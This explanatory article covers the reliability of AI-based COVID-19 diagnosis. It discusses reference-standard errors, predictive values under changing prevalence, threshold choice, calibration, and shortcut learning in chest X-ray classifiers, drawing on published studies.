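# The reliability of AI-based COVID-19 diagnosis and why its detections still need human review

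## What these systems detect and how their errors are counted

AI-based COVID-19 diagnosis is the use of machine-learning software to judge whether a person has COVID-19 from evidence other than a laboratory test for the virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2. The evidence may be a chest X-ray, a computed tomography (CT) scan, a list of symptoms, a recording of coughing or speech, or heart rate and skin temperature readings from a watch. Researchers have built such systems since early 2020. Many scored very well in the papers that introduced them but much worse on new patients, so a qualified person still needs to check their output before anyone acts on it.

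Early interest in these systems came from a shortage of tests in the first months of the pandemic. Doctors confirm COVID-19 with RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), a laboratory test that finds the virus's genetic material in a swab from the nose or throat. Cochrane's *Updated Review* says the test needed specialist equipment and took at least 24 hours. Hospitals already had X-ray machines and CT scanners. The review *COVID-19 infection* reports that in early February 2020 some Chinese experts proposed using CT for diagnosis where RT-PCR was unavailable. According to *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19*, China's National Health Commission added chest CT to the fifth edition of its diagnosis and treatment programme and removed it in the sixth. Software that read the scans could give a result even sooner, without the wait for a radiologist.

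Laboratories then expanded their capacity quickly, and many now return an RT-PCR result within hours, according to *Complementary Roles of RT-PCR and Next-Generation Sequencing* (Georgakopoulou and Pitiriga, 2026). Antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins, give a result in 15 to 30 minutes, can be used at home and cost roughly $5 to $50 in the United States, according to the CDC's *Overview of Testing for SARS-CoV-2*. They miss more infections than RT-PCR does, but where they are sold, speed is now a much weaker argument for AI-based diagnosis.

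### Four meanings of "detecting COVID-19"

"COVID-19 detection" can mean detecting infection, infectiousness, COVID-19 pneumonia, or a bodily change, such as a fever, that has many possible causes.

A person is infected when the virus is present in the body, and infectious while shedding live virus that others can catch. Laboratories test for infectiousness by trying to grow the virus from a sample. *Duration of SARS-CoV-2 shedding* (Oordt-Speets, Spinardi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which 44% to 50% of samples grew virus from the day before symptoms or diagnosis to the fifth day after. By day 9, the share was 11%. RT-PCR can stay positive for weeks or months, long after infectiousness ends, because it also detects fragments of dead virus.

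Chest X-rays and CT scans can show pneumonia, which is inflammation of the lungs, but many COVID-19 infections never cause it. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published X-ray models on British hospital data and tested them on patients elsewhere. The best model missed 99% of infected patients in Spain whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists. A better model would not have helped much, since the images held no visible disease. CT shows finer detail but has the same limit. According to a figure cited in *COVID-19 infection*, 17.9% of patients with non-severe disease had no abnormality on either X-ray or CT. Other pneumonias can also look like the one COVID-19 causes. Ebrahimzadeh, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19*, concluded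 that chest CT may be more useful for ruling out COVID-19 than for distinguishing it from other respiratory illnesses.

Symptoms, coughs, speech and wearable signals reveal only a change in the body. A cough recording captures the sound of irritated airways, but influenza irritates them too. A watch can detect a raised resting heart rate, which may follow an infection, a hard run or poor sleep. *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19* (Arevalo-Rodriguez, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that around 20% of infected people never develop symptoms, so a symptom checker has nothing to assess in those cases.

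These systems infer infection from lung damage or from a bodily change that often accompanies infection, even when developers say that they detect it. None of their inputs shows whether a person is infectious.

### One case, from X-ray to decision

*A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that ran in 12 Minnesota hospitals from November 2020. When a patient in the emergency department has a chest X-ray, the software fetches the image from the hospital's archive. A screening step sets aside images too odd to classify, such as a side view filed as a frontal one, for a person to inspect; in development it rejected about 10% of all images. Another program outlines the lungs so that the next step concentrates on lung tissue. Then the classifier, the part that has learned from examples, turns the image into a score between 0 and 1, and the software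 writes the score into the patient's electronic record.

Sun and colleagues stored the score for research. To use such a score in patient care, a hospital must choose a threshold above which the system labels a case positive. Based on the result, staff may isolate a flagged patient and order a swab, or send a cleared patient to an ordinary ward. Human review belongs before staff act, and requires a qualified person to check the result and have the power to overrule it.

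The choice of threshold affects which errors a system makes. In the Minnesota hospitals, half of the patients with COVID-19 scored about 0.1 or lower, while a quarter scored 0.8 or higher. A threshold of 0.5 would have classified at least half of the infected patients as negative. A lower threshold would have detected more of them but also flagged more uninfected patients.

The classifier is a mathematical function with between about half a million and 87 million adjustable numbers in the ten models that Harkness and colleagues compared. Developers train it on images already labeled 1 for COVID-19 or 0 for anything else. The function produces a score *s* for each image, and a formula calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the score is. The usual formula, cross-entropy, gives a loss of −log(*s*) for an infected patient and −log(1 − *s*) for an uninfected one. For an infected patient,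 a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The training procedure then adjusts every number slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of images.

Sun and colleagues had 2,220 positive X-rays from their own hospitals and 36,288 negative ones, so a classifier that labeled every X-ray negative would have been right 94% of the time. To prevent this, they averaged the loss separately over the positives and the negatives and trained the system to reduce whichever average was higher. Such a system is given no description of pneumonia, so it learns whatever image features go with the label, including shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

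### The swab test behind the labels

The 1s and 0s come from a reference standard, the test or judgement that developers treat as the truth. For COVID-19, this is usually RT-PCR. The laboratory extracts the virus's genetic material (RNA) from the swab, copies it into DNA and multiplies chosen stretches of it in repeated cycles until a fluorescent signal crosses a set level. Georgakopoulou and Pitiriga distinguish the assay's ability to detect a known amount of RNA, which is high, from the chance that it detects infection in a patient, which also depends on when and how someone took the swab.

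RT-PCR tests rarely give false positives, according to Wikramaratna, Paton and colleagues (2020) in *Estimating the false-negative test probability of SARS-CoV-2 by RT-PCR*. They miss infections more often. *Variation in False-Negative Rate* (Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,330 samples from seven studies to estimate the share of infected people the test misses on each day. The share was 38% on the day symptoms began and fell to its lowest point, 20%, three days later. Before symptoms it was far higher, still 67% on the day before they typically start. These estimates are rough. The interval for the day of onset runs from 18% to 65%. Hopkins NCRC, a Johns Hopkins project that appraised pandemic research, pointed out that nobody had recorded when the patients caught the virus, so the team assumed that infection came five days before symptoms. But *Insight into the practical performance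 of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2*, a cohort study that also used antibody tests to find infections RT-PCR had missed, found similar rates among 60 people with symptoms, 34% on the day of onset and 11% four days later.

Averages over all first tests look better. Arevalo-Rodriguez and colleagues combined 34 studies with 12,057 confirmed cases and found that the first swab missed 13%. They rated the certainty of this as very low, and expected the true figure in a comparable setting to fall anywhere between 2% and 54%. Their method also counts a miss only if the same person tested positive later. Kortela, Kirjavainen and colleagues (2021), in *Real-life clinical sensitivity of SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR test in symptomatic patients*, measured the effect of this restriction among hospital inpatients in the Helsinki region in March and April 2020. The test found 85.7% of infections when they counted only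 patients who eventually tested positive, and 67.5% when they also counted patients who never tested positive but whom doctors strongly suspected of having COVID-19. Some of these patients presumably had another illness, so the true sensitivity is probably between the two figures. For a single swab in the first days of symptoms, 60% to 90% is a fair working range.

*An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* explains that this UK database puts anyone with at least one positive swab in its positive group and anyone with only negative swabs in its negative group. An infected patient whose only swab missed the virus is therefore wrongly labelled 0 in the training data, and the loss function penalises the classifier for correctly giving that patient a high score.

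Labeling X-rays by swab date causes further errors. Harkness and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the patient had a positive swab within a six-week window around it, whereas their Spanish data allowed only 24 hours on either side. Their best model produced the most false positives on X-rays taken one to five days outside the window, and the team suspects that some of these showed real traces of the disease. Viral RNA can also linger for up to 90 days, according to the CDC, so a patient who has recovered from COVID-19 and returns with bacterial pneumonia may be wrongly labeled positive.

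Sun and colleagues avoided missed infections among their training negatives by using X-rays from October 2016 to early March 2020, almost all from before the virus was circulating. However, the positive and negative images then differ in date as well as disease, so a model may learn to separate them by features unrelated to the disease. A CT study, *The diagnostic performance of deep-learning-based CT severity score to identify COVID-19 pneumonia*, reclassified patients with a positive scan and a negative swab using later swabs or the final diagnosis. Without such a check, readers will count these cases as false alarms by the scan or infections missed by the swab, depending on which test they trust. When Ai and colleagues compared CT with RT-PCR in 1,014 patients in China, 75% of those with a negative swab had a positive scan, according to the summary in *COVID-19 infection*.

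### Counting the errors

Take 100 invented patients, 20 of whom have COVID-19, and suppose for the moment that their true condition is certain.

| | Has COVID-19 | Does not have COVID-19 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System flags** | 16 true positives | 8 false positives | 24 |
| **System clears** | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 76 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, is 20 in 100, or 20%. Sensitivity, the share of infected people whom the system flags, is 16 in 20, or 80%. Specificity, the share of uninfected people whom it clears, is 72 in 80, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 16 in 24, or 67%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cleared people who do not have it, is 72 in 76, or 95%.

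A doctor with a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In this example, one flag in three is wrong even though the specificity is 90%. The PPV also falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Overall accuracy, 88% here, is a poor guide because a system that flagged none of the 100 patients would still be 80% accurate.

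If RT-PCR is the reference standard and misses 4 of the 20 infected patients, any of those 4 that the system flags count as false positives. If it flags 3 of them, its apparent specificity drops from 90% to 87% and its apparent PPV from 67% to 54%, even though its output is unchanged. If RT-PCR instead misses the same 4 patients as the system, the apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%, because those 4 are counted as uninfected. This is a real possibility whenever both methods tend to miss the same patients, such as those at a very early stage of infection.

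All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random infected person scores higher than a random uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A hospital cannot tell from a high AUC how many false alarms to expect at its chosen threshold.

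All of these measures also depend on which data the researchers used. Internal validation tests a system on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and external validation tests it on data from a source not used in training. Before their system went live, Sun and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.80 on a later month of X-rays from their own hospitals, 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory University. The external figures better predict how the system would perform at a hospital about to install it, but external data can also inflate results. Indiana's negative X-rays all dated from 2019 and its positive ones from 2020, so a model could have scored higher there by picking up differences between the two years. The AUC was lowest at Emory, where all the X-rays came from the same five months of 2020.

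## How prevalence and thresholds produce false alarms

Hospital staff can calculate a system's PPV and NPV with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The calculation requires the system's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence of COVID-19 among the patients the hospital tests.

### From sensitivity and specificity to predictive values

Call the prevalence π. The chance that a randomly chosen patient is both infected and flagged is sensitivity × π. The chance that the patient is uninfected and flagged anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Every flagged patient belongs to one of these groups, so the PPV is

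PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The same reasoning for cleared patients gives

NPV = (specificity × (1 − π)) / [specificity × (1 − π) + (1 − sensitivity) × π]

*COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs* (Murphy, Smits and colleagues, 2020) compared a commercial chest X-ray system with six radiologists in the Netherlands. At one threshold, the system had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 61%. The Minnesota hospitals where Sun and colleagues ran their own system provide two realistic prevalences for a worked example. In that system's first week there, in November 2020, 20.4% of the patients it scored had COVID-19. Between January and mid-March 2021, 4.8% did.

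At the lower prevalence of 4.8%, 48 of every 1,000 patients have COVID-19 and 952 do not. With a sensitivity of 85%, the system flags about 41 of the infected patients and misses 7. With a specificity of 61%, it clears about 581 of the uninfected patients and flags the other 371. Of the 412 patients flagged, 41 have COVID-19, so the PPV is about 10%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20.4% | Prevalence 4.8% |
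|---|---|---|
| Infected | 204 | 48 |
| Infected and flagged (85%) | 173 | 41 |
| Infected and missed (15%) | 31 | 7 |
| Uninfected | 796 | 952 |
| Uninfected and flagged (39%) | 310 | 371 |
| Uninfected and cleared (61%) | 486 | 581 |
| PPV | 173/483 = 36% | 41/412 = 10% |
| NPV | 486/517 = 94% | 581/588 = 99% |

False alarms rise only modestly between the two columns, from 310 to 371. The PPV drops sharply mainly because there are fewer infected patients to find. In the Dutch test set, where 223 of 454 patients had a positive swab, the same threshold gave a PPV of 68%. A hospital that relied on that figure would expect about two in three flags to be correct, but at 4.8% prevalence only one in ten would be.

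The negative predictive value (NPV) rises from 94% at 20.4% prevalence to 99% at 4.8%, mostly because the disease is rarer. At 4.8% prevalence, 95.2% of patients are uninfected before anyone runs the software, so a negative result raises the probability that a patient is uninfected by less than four percentage points, compared with more than fourteen at 20.4% prevalence.

A flag multiplies the odds of infection by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.85/0.39, or about 2.2. At 4.8% prevalence, a flag therefore raises the odds from 1:20 to only about 1:9. For half the flags to be right at that prevalence, with sensitivity still at 85%, specificity would have to reach about 96%.

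*Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* (Kriza, Amenta et al., 2021) reviewed twelve studies that compared AI systems with human readers. Specificity on the test sets ranged from 61%, which is low, to 96%. The CT system with 96% specificity also had a sensitivity of 95%, but both figures came from an internal validation on only 119 patients. Even if they held up elsewhere, only about 54% of the system's positive results would be correct at 4.8% prevalence.

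### A rib-fracture detector with the same problem

Software from after the first year of the pandemic can also have a low PPV. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran a fracture detector on every chest and rib X-ray from an emergency department in northern Taiwan between April and July 2023, without showing doctors its output. The specificity was 93.3% and the sensitivity 74.5%, but radiologists reported a fracture in only 2.8% of visits, so the PPV was 24.2%. The system raised 431 true alarms and 1,357 false ones, and missed 148 fractures.

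The earlier test on stored images did not reveal this. Precision (another name for PPV) was 96.6% in that test, but 257 of the 262 images showed a fracture, so software that flagged every image would have reached 98%.

Some of the false alarms in the emergency department were probably real fractures, because the reference standard was the radiologist's written report, and radiologists miss rib fractures on plain X-rays. Huang and colleagues checked 11 disputed cases in which the patient had also had a CT scan, and seven were fractures. In the other four, the software had flagged the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a chest-tube marker and image noise. The team chose these cases partly for their clinical interest, so the seven-in-eleven rate can't be applied to all 1,357. But if about a third of the supposed false alarms were real fractures, the true PPV would be 50%.

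### Moving the threshold

A hospital has little control over prevalence, but it can choose the threshold. The Dutch study reports three threshold settings for the same X-ray system. The table applies each to 1,000 patients at 4.8% prevalence.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 85% | 29 | 19 | 143 | 17% |
| 75% / 78% | 36 | 12 | 209 | 15% |
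| 85% / 61% | 41 | 7 | 371 | 10% |

The number of false alarms for each extra case found rises steeply as the threshold falls. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 75% finds about 7 more infected patients and adds 67 false alarms, or roughly 9 for each extra case. Raising it from 75% to 85% finds about 5 more and adds 162, or roughly 34 for each. At 20.4% prevalence, the same steps add about 2 and 7 false alarms per extra case, so a threshold that made sense in November could be hard to justify by February.

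All three rows come from one system with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC depends only on the order in which the system ranks patients, so it can't help in choosing between the rows. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but the estimates would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly have cancer. They conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

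Their alternative is to derive the threshold from the consequences of the decision. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. Treatment is then worthwhile for any patient whose probability of disease is at least 10%, because at 10% there are nine healthy patients for each sick one and the good and harm balance. In general, at a threshold probability *p*, up to (1 − *p*)/*p* false positives are acceptable per true positive. That is 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at a threshold of 40%. For the ovarian model, specialists from several countries considering the same decision proposed thresholds throughout that range.

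Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The index is 0.45, 0.53 and 0.46 for the three X-ray settings, so this method selects the middle one regardless of the prevalence or the harm of a missed case. Another common method is to fix a sensitivity in advance, such as 85%. Van Calster and colleagues object that this has no basis in decision theory, although it sounds reasonable, and the X-ray figures support their objection. A hospital that requires 85% sensitivity accepts 7 false alarms for each extra case detected in one season and 34 in another, probably without knowing it.

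### Calibration, and why thresholds do not travel

Choosing a 10% threshold for what it implies about harm makes sense only if a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of disease. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed proportions is called calibration. In a well-calibrated system, about 30 of every 100 patients who score 0.3 are infected. A system can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated.

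A model can be well calibrated even if it gives infected patients low scores. Half of the COVID-19 patients in Minnesota scored about 0.1 or lower, which is poor ranking, but a score of 0.1 would still be accurate if one in ten of all the patients who received it were infected. To check calibration, a hospital has to group patients by score and count the infections in each group. A cruder test is to compare the average score with the prevalence.

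A change in prevalence is enough to break calibration. If a system is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the patients are infected, a score of 0.8 means the odds of infection are 4 to 1. Such training sets are common, and 512 of the 994 images in the last stage of training for the Dutch X-ray system came from COVID-19 patients. At a hospital with 4.8% prevalence, the starting odds are about one-twentieth as high, so a score of 0.8 means a probability of about 17%, and a score of 0.1 means about 0.6%. Staff who set the threshold at 0.1 might expect nine false alarms for each infected patient among those scoring right at the threshold, but they would get nearly 180.

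This kind of error is fairly easy to correct if the hospital has local results. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* names two usual methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns the old scores into new probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a stepped line that never goes down. Neither method ranks a patient above someone who had a higher score, so the probabilities improve but the system gets no better at separating patients who have the disease from those who don't.

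In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at four English hospital trusts. They set each network's threshold to give 85% sensitivity on patients from its home trust, then used the network unchanged at the other trusts. Average sensitivity was 67% in Portsmouth, 71% in Birmingham and 76% in Oxford. It reached 85% only in Bedfordshire, where it was 86%, but the test set there contained just 29 infected patients.

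When the team reset the thresholds using local data, sensitivity rose to 79% in Portsmouth, 88% in Birmingham and 80% in Oxford. The networks, their scores and the AUC did not change. In Birmingham, changing the threshold alone reduced the number of infected patients the software missed from 29 in 100 to 12. However, resetting thresholds can produce more false positives, and it requires a hospital to have already seen some confirmed cases, so it cannot be done at the very start of an outbreak.

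Changes over time cause the same trouble as differences between places. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (Roland, Böck and colleagues, 2022) reports that a hospital in Linz, Austria, had 291 positives among 6,504 tested cases (4.5%) from March to October 2020, and 785 among 2,636 (30%) in November and December. Blood values in infected patients also drifted from month to month, and the researchers point out that new variants and changes in RT-PCR testing can alter the relation between a patient's results and the label. They trained a model on data up to October and measured its AUC in November, as a hospital might before using it. The AUC in December was significantly different.

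Recalibration cannot help when the disease looks different in the new population. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues (2023) ran the Dutch X-ray software on 3,231 people in Lesotho and South Africa, 168 of whom had COVID-19. Most of the infected people had mild symptoms and no visible pneumonia, and the AUC was 0.60, too low for any threshold to separate infected from uninfected people well. The 1,000-patient table above is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a sensitivity and specificity measured on sick patients in a Dutch emergency department would hold in Minnesota.

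### What each kind of error costs

A false positive can needlessly put a patient in isolation for days. More dangerously, staff may stop looking for the real cause of the symptoms, leaving heart failure or bacterial pneumonia untreated. If the hospital keeps its COVID-19 patients in a shared bay, a wrongly flagged patient may catch the virus there.

Each false alarm in a hospital uses up a side room, protective equipment and a swab. At 4.8% prevalence, the X-ray system would flag 412 of every 1,000 patients, and few hospitals could isolate that many. Huang and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many false alerts that they start to ignore correct ones. Outside the hospital, people who isolate because of a false alarm miss work, school and time with others.

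After a false negative, an infected patient may go without monitoring, or without antiviral drugs in the first days of illness, when they work best. Others on the ward may be harmed more than the patient. Staff who trust the result put the patient in an open bay, next to people who are already ill, and use less protection when caring for the patient. In the community, someone with a negative result may take less care and meet more people than if they had not been tested.

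Van Calster and colleagues note that in medicine a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, but that the balance varies with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. A missed infection on a cancer ward could kill several people. Missing one in a young adult who lives alone may do very little harm, while a false alarm could cost that person a week's wages.

### Weighing the errors against each other

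Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, give a formula that puts these costs on one scale. It calculates the expected utility (EU) of a test, meaning its average benefit per person tested:

EU = π × [(u₁₁ − u₀₁) × sensitivity + u₀₁] + (1 − π) × [(u₀₀ − u₁₀) × specificity + u₁₀]

Each *u* is the value of one outcome. The left-hand digit is the system's output and the right-hand digit is the truth, with 1 for infected and 0 for uninfected, so u₁₀ is the value of a false positive. The team measured everything in infections prevented and assigned these values:

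| Outcome | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True positive, u₁₁ | R − ε | Isolation prevents the R infections this person would have caused, at a cost of ε |
| False positive, u₁₀ | −ε | Isolation costs ε and prevents nothing |
| True negative, u₀₀ | 0 | Nothing changes |
| False negative, u₀₁ | −δ | False reassurance causes δ extra infections |

R is the average number of people whom one infected person would go on to infect. The cost ε covers harm from isolation to a person's health or education. If ε is 0.02, fifty isolations do as much harm as one infection, and if it is 0.2, five do. Putting these values into the formula and collecting terms gives a version that is easier to read:

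EU = π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − π × (1 − sensitivity) × δ − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε

This example assumes a population with 2% prevalence and a detector with 65% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the figures Coppock and colleagues use to illustrate a very simple rule that flags anyone with symptoms. It also assumes that each detected case prevents one infection (R = 1) and that a false negative does no added harm (δ = 0).

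With 2% prevalence, 65% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, the detector correctly flags 13 of every 1,000 people tested and wrongly flags 196, so 209 people isolate. The correct flags prevent 13 infections. If one isolation does 0.02 times as much harm as an infection, the 209 isolations do as much harm as about 4 infections, and the expected utility is +0.009 per test. If one isolation does 0.2 times as much harm, the isolations do as much harm as about 42 infections, and the expected utility falls to −0.029 per test, so not testing would be better even though the detector is equally accurate.

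The break-even burden of responding to a flag is 0.013/0.209, or 0.062, which is also the detector's PPV. The two match because, when δ is zero, the expected utility is positive only if ε is less than R × PPV. The PPV therefore limits how burdensome the response to a flag can be, and any harm from false reassurance lowers that limit. When the team set δ to 0.25, the expected utility in the low-burden case fell from +0.009 to +0.007.

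The same reasoning applies to the X-ray system, again with R at 1, δ at zero and isolation at 0.2. In November, at 20.4% prevalence, its PPV of 36% was well above the 20% needed to justify isolation, and a policy of isolating every flagged patient would have had an expected utility of +0.077 per patient. A few weeks later, at 4.8% prevalence, the PPV was 10% and the same policy would have done net harm, with an expected utility of −0.042 per patient.

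These results are rough because the formula assumes isolation is perfectly effective, omits any benefit to the patient from earlier treatment, and relies on ε, which nobody knows precisely. But a hospital can change ε by changing what it does after a flag. If staff check the X-ray, take a swab and isolate the patient only until the result comes back, a false alarm means a few hours in a side room instead of possibly days, and a detector with a low PPV can still be worth using.

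## Why chest-scan classifiers failed outside the data they learned from

Resetting a threshold helps only if a system still gives infected patients higher scores than uninfected ones at the new hospital. Many early chest X-ray classifiers failed to do this because their scores depended on image features unrelated to COVID-19.

The classifiers' published results had looked excellent. *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) cites two of the best known. DarkCOVIDNet's developers reported 98.8% accuracy using a dataset with 127 COVID-19 images. COVID-Net's developers used 358 COVID-19 images and reported 93.3% accuracy and 91% sensitivity.

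A team in Glasgow ran COVID-Net on 3,289 X-rays from local emergency patients, of which 249 (7.6%) were positive for COVID-19. *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* reports an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. COVID-Net flagged 99% of the positive images, but only 7% of its flags were right, so flagging every image would have worked just as well. Another published classifier, DeepCOVID-XR, reached an AUC of 0.65 and found only 7% of the positives. The team's own classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on the same images.

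### How a classifier comes to recognise the source

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 500 COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital and 500 negative X-rays from another. Radiographers place a small "L" or "R" beside the patient to mark the side of the body, and the two hospitals use letters in different styles. Because the letter looks almost identical on every image from the same hospital, it is much easier to learn than pneumonia, whose shadows vary in position and density and are absent in many infected patients.

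Training reinforces anything that lowers the loss. A classifier that outputs 0.99 for one style of letter and 0.01 for the other has a loss of about 0.01 on every image. Using the faint shadows in the lungs would then barely lower the loss, so training makes only tiny further changes and the classifier may never learn to detect them.

Internal validation does not expose the problem because the held-out images come from the same two hospitals, so the letter still matches the label and the result is almost perfect. At a third hospital, every image has the same style of letter, whether or not the patient is infected. The classifier then flags nearly everyone if that style resembles the first hospital's, or clears nearly everyone if it resembles the second's. COVID-Net and DeepCOVID-XR erred in these opposite directions in Glasgow. A badly placed threshold could also have caused those errors,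 but not the low AUCs.

Hospitals also differ in their scanners, image-processing software, cropping and patients' posture. When one hospital supplies all the scans of infected patients and another supplies all the scans of uninfected patients, a classifier can use any of these differences to tell the two groups apart. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, the researcher Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding. Developers can normally correct for differences between hospitals by comparing infected and uninfected patients within the same hospital, but they can't do so here because neither hospital has both.

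### Letters, shoulders and image edges

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year, tested whether this had happened. Using two datasets, the researchers trained classifiers in the same way as several earlier papers and then examined what the classifiers had learned.

| | Positive X-rays | Negative X-rays |
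|---|---|---|
| **Dataset I** | 408, from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120, from one hospital in the United States |
| **Dataset II** | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

Dataset I follows the usual design of early 2020, when COVID-19 X-rays were scarce and older X-rays were plentiful. Dataset II was supposed to be safer because both halves came from the same region and were published by the same research team.

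Their main network was DenseNet-121, a common design for reading X-rays. They started from a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and gave it 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest findings. They made sure that no patient's images appeared in both the training and test data. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team built and audited hundreds of models, because chance variation can lead the same training procedure to produce many different classifiers.

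The classifiers trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I, but the team wrote that these classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Those trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on Dataset I, so a shared region did not prevent the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several less troubling explanations for this drop. Large networks might be especially prone to learning irrelevant detail, but two simpler models showed the same drop, as did a version with one output instead of 15. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently. Images from scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. But the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist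 had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then looked for the features behind the scores, first with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an X-ray *x* with many reference X-rays *x′*, here negative ones from the training data. For pixel *i* it calculates

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

where *f* is the classifier's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that blends the two images. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the reference and if changing it would change the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the side letters, as well as arrows that journal authors had drawn on their figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

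In the second method, the team trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. Converting an image and then converting it back had to return the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the label. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, so a classifier could have learned real signs of disease from these data. But they also added and removed side letters and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to their new class.

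Neither method proves that a particular feature matters, so the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the letters on one positive and one negative image. This raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

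These are single examples, and the size of the effect would vary from image to image, but they show that a change with no medical meaning can reverse a diagnosis. An unfamiliar letter may hide a real infection as easily as it causes a false alarm.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They measured a loss of half the performance on external data, but their argument about the other half is less direct. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or from back to front, almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. If infected patients are sicker at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier can use the view as a shortcut at both, and external validation will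 not reveal it. It is unknown how much of the remaining performance came from such shared shortcuts.

### Children, missing lungs and sharpness

A 2021 systematic review found that 16 of the 62 papers it examined in detail took their pneumonia controls from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A classifier trained on these images can score very well by distinguishing children from adults. Many of the papers did not mention the children's ages.

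Maguolo and Nanni removed the lung region from every X-ray and trained networks on what was left. The networks could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and nearly 1. They also predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. For comparison, DeepCOVID-XR scored 0.65 in Glasgow on X-rays that included the lungs.

Other shortcuts affect the whole image, so cropping cannot remove them. Haynes and colleagues found one in covid-xray-5k, a widely used public dataset. Its negative X-rays were no larger than 500 by 500 pixels, while the COVID-19 images ranged up to 3,500 pixels. Developers shrink all images to one size before training, but those that started with more detail can still look sharper.

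Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built a test for this kind of difference. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups and altered the sharpness of one group. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, a network trained to separate the groups could use only sharpness. They trained a second network the same way on contrast. Before using the detectors, they checked them on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to guessing. When the team added an artificial difference in sharpness or contrast, the detectors separated the two groups perfectly.

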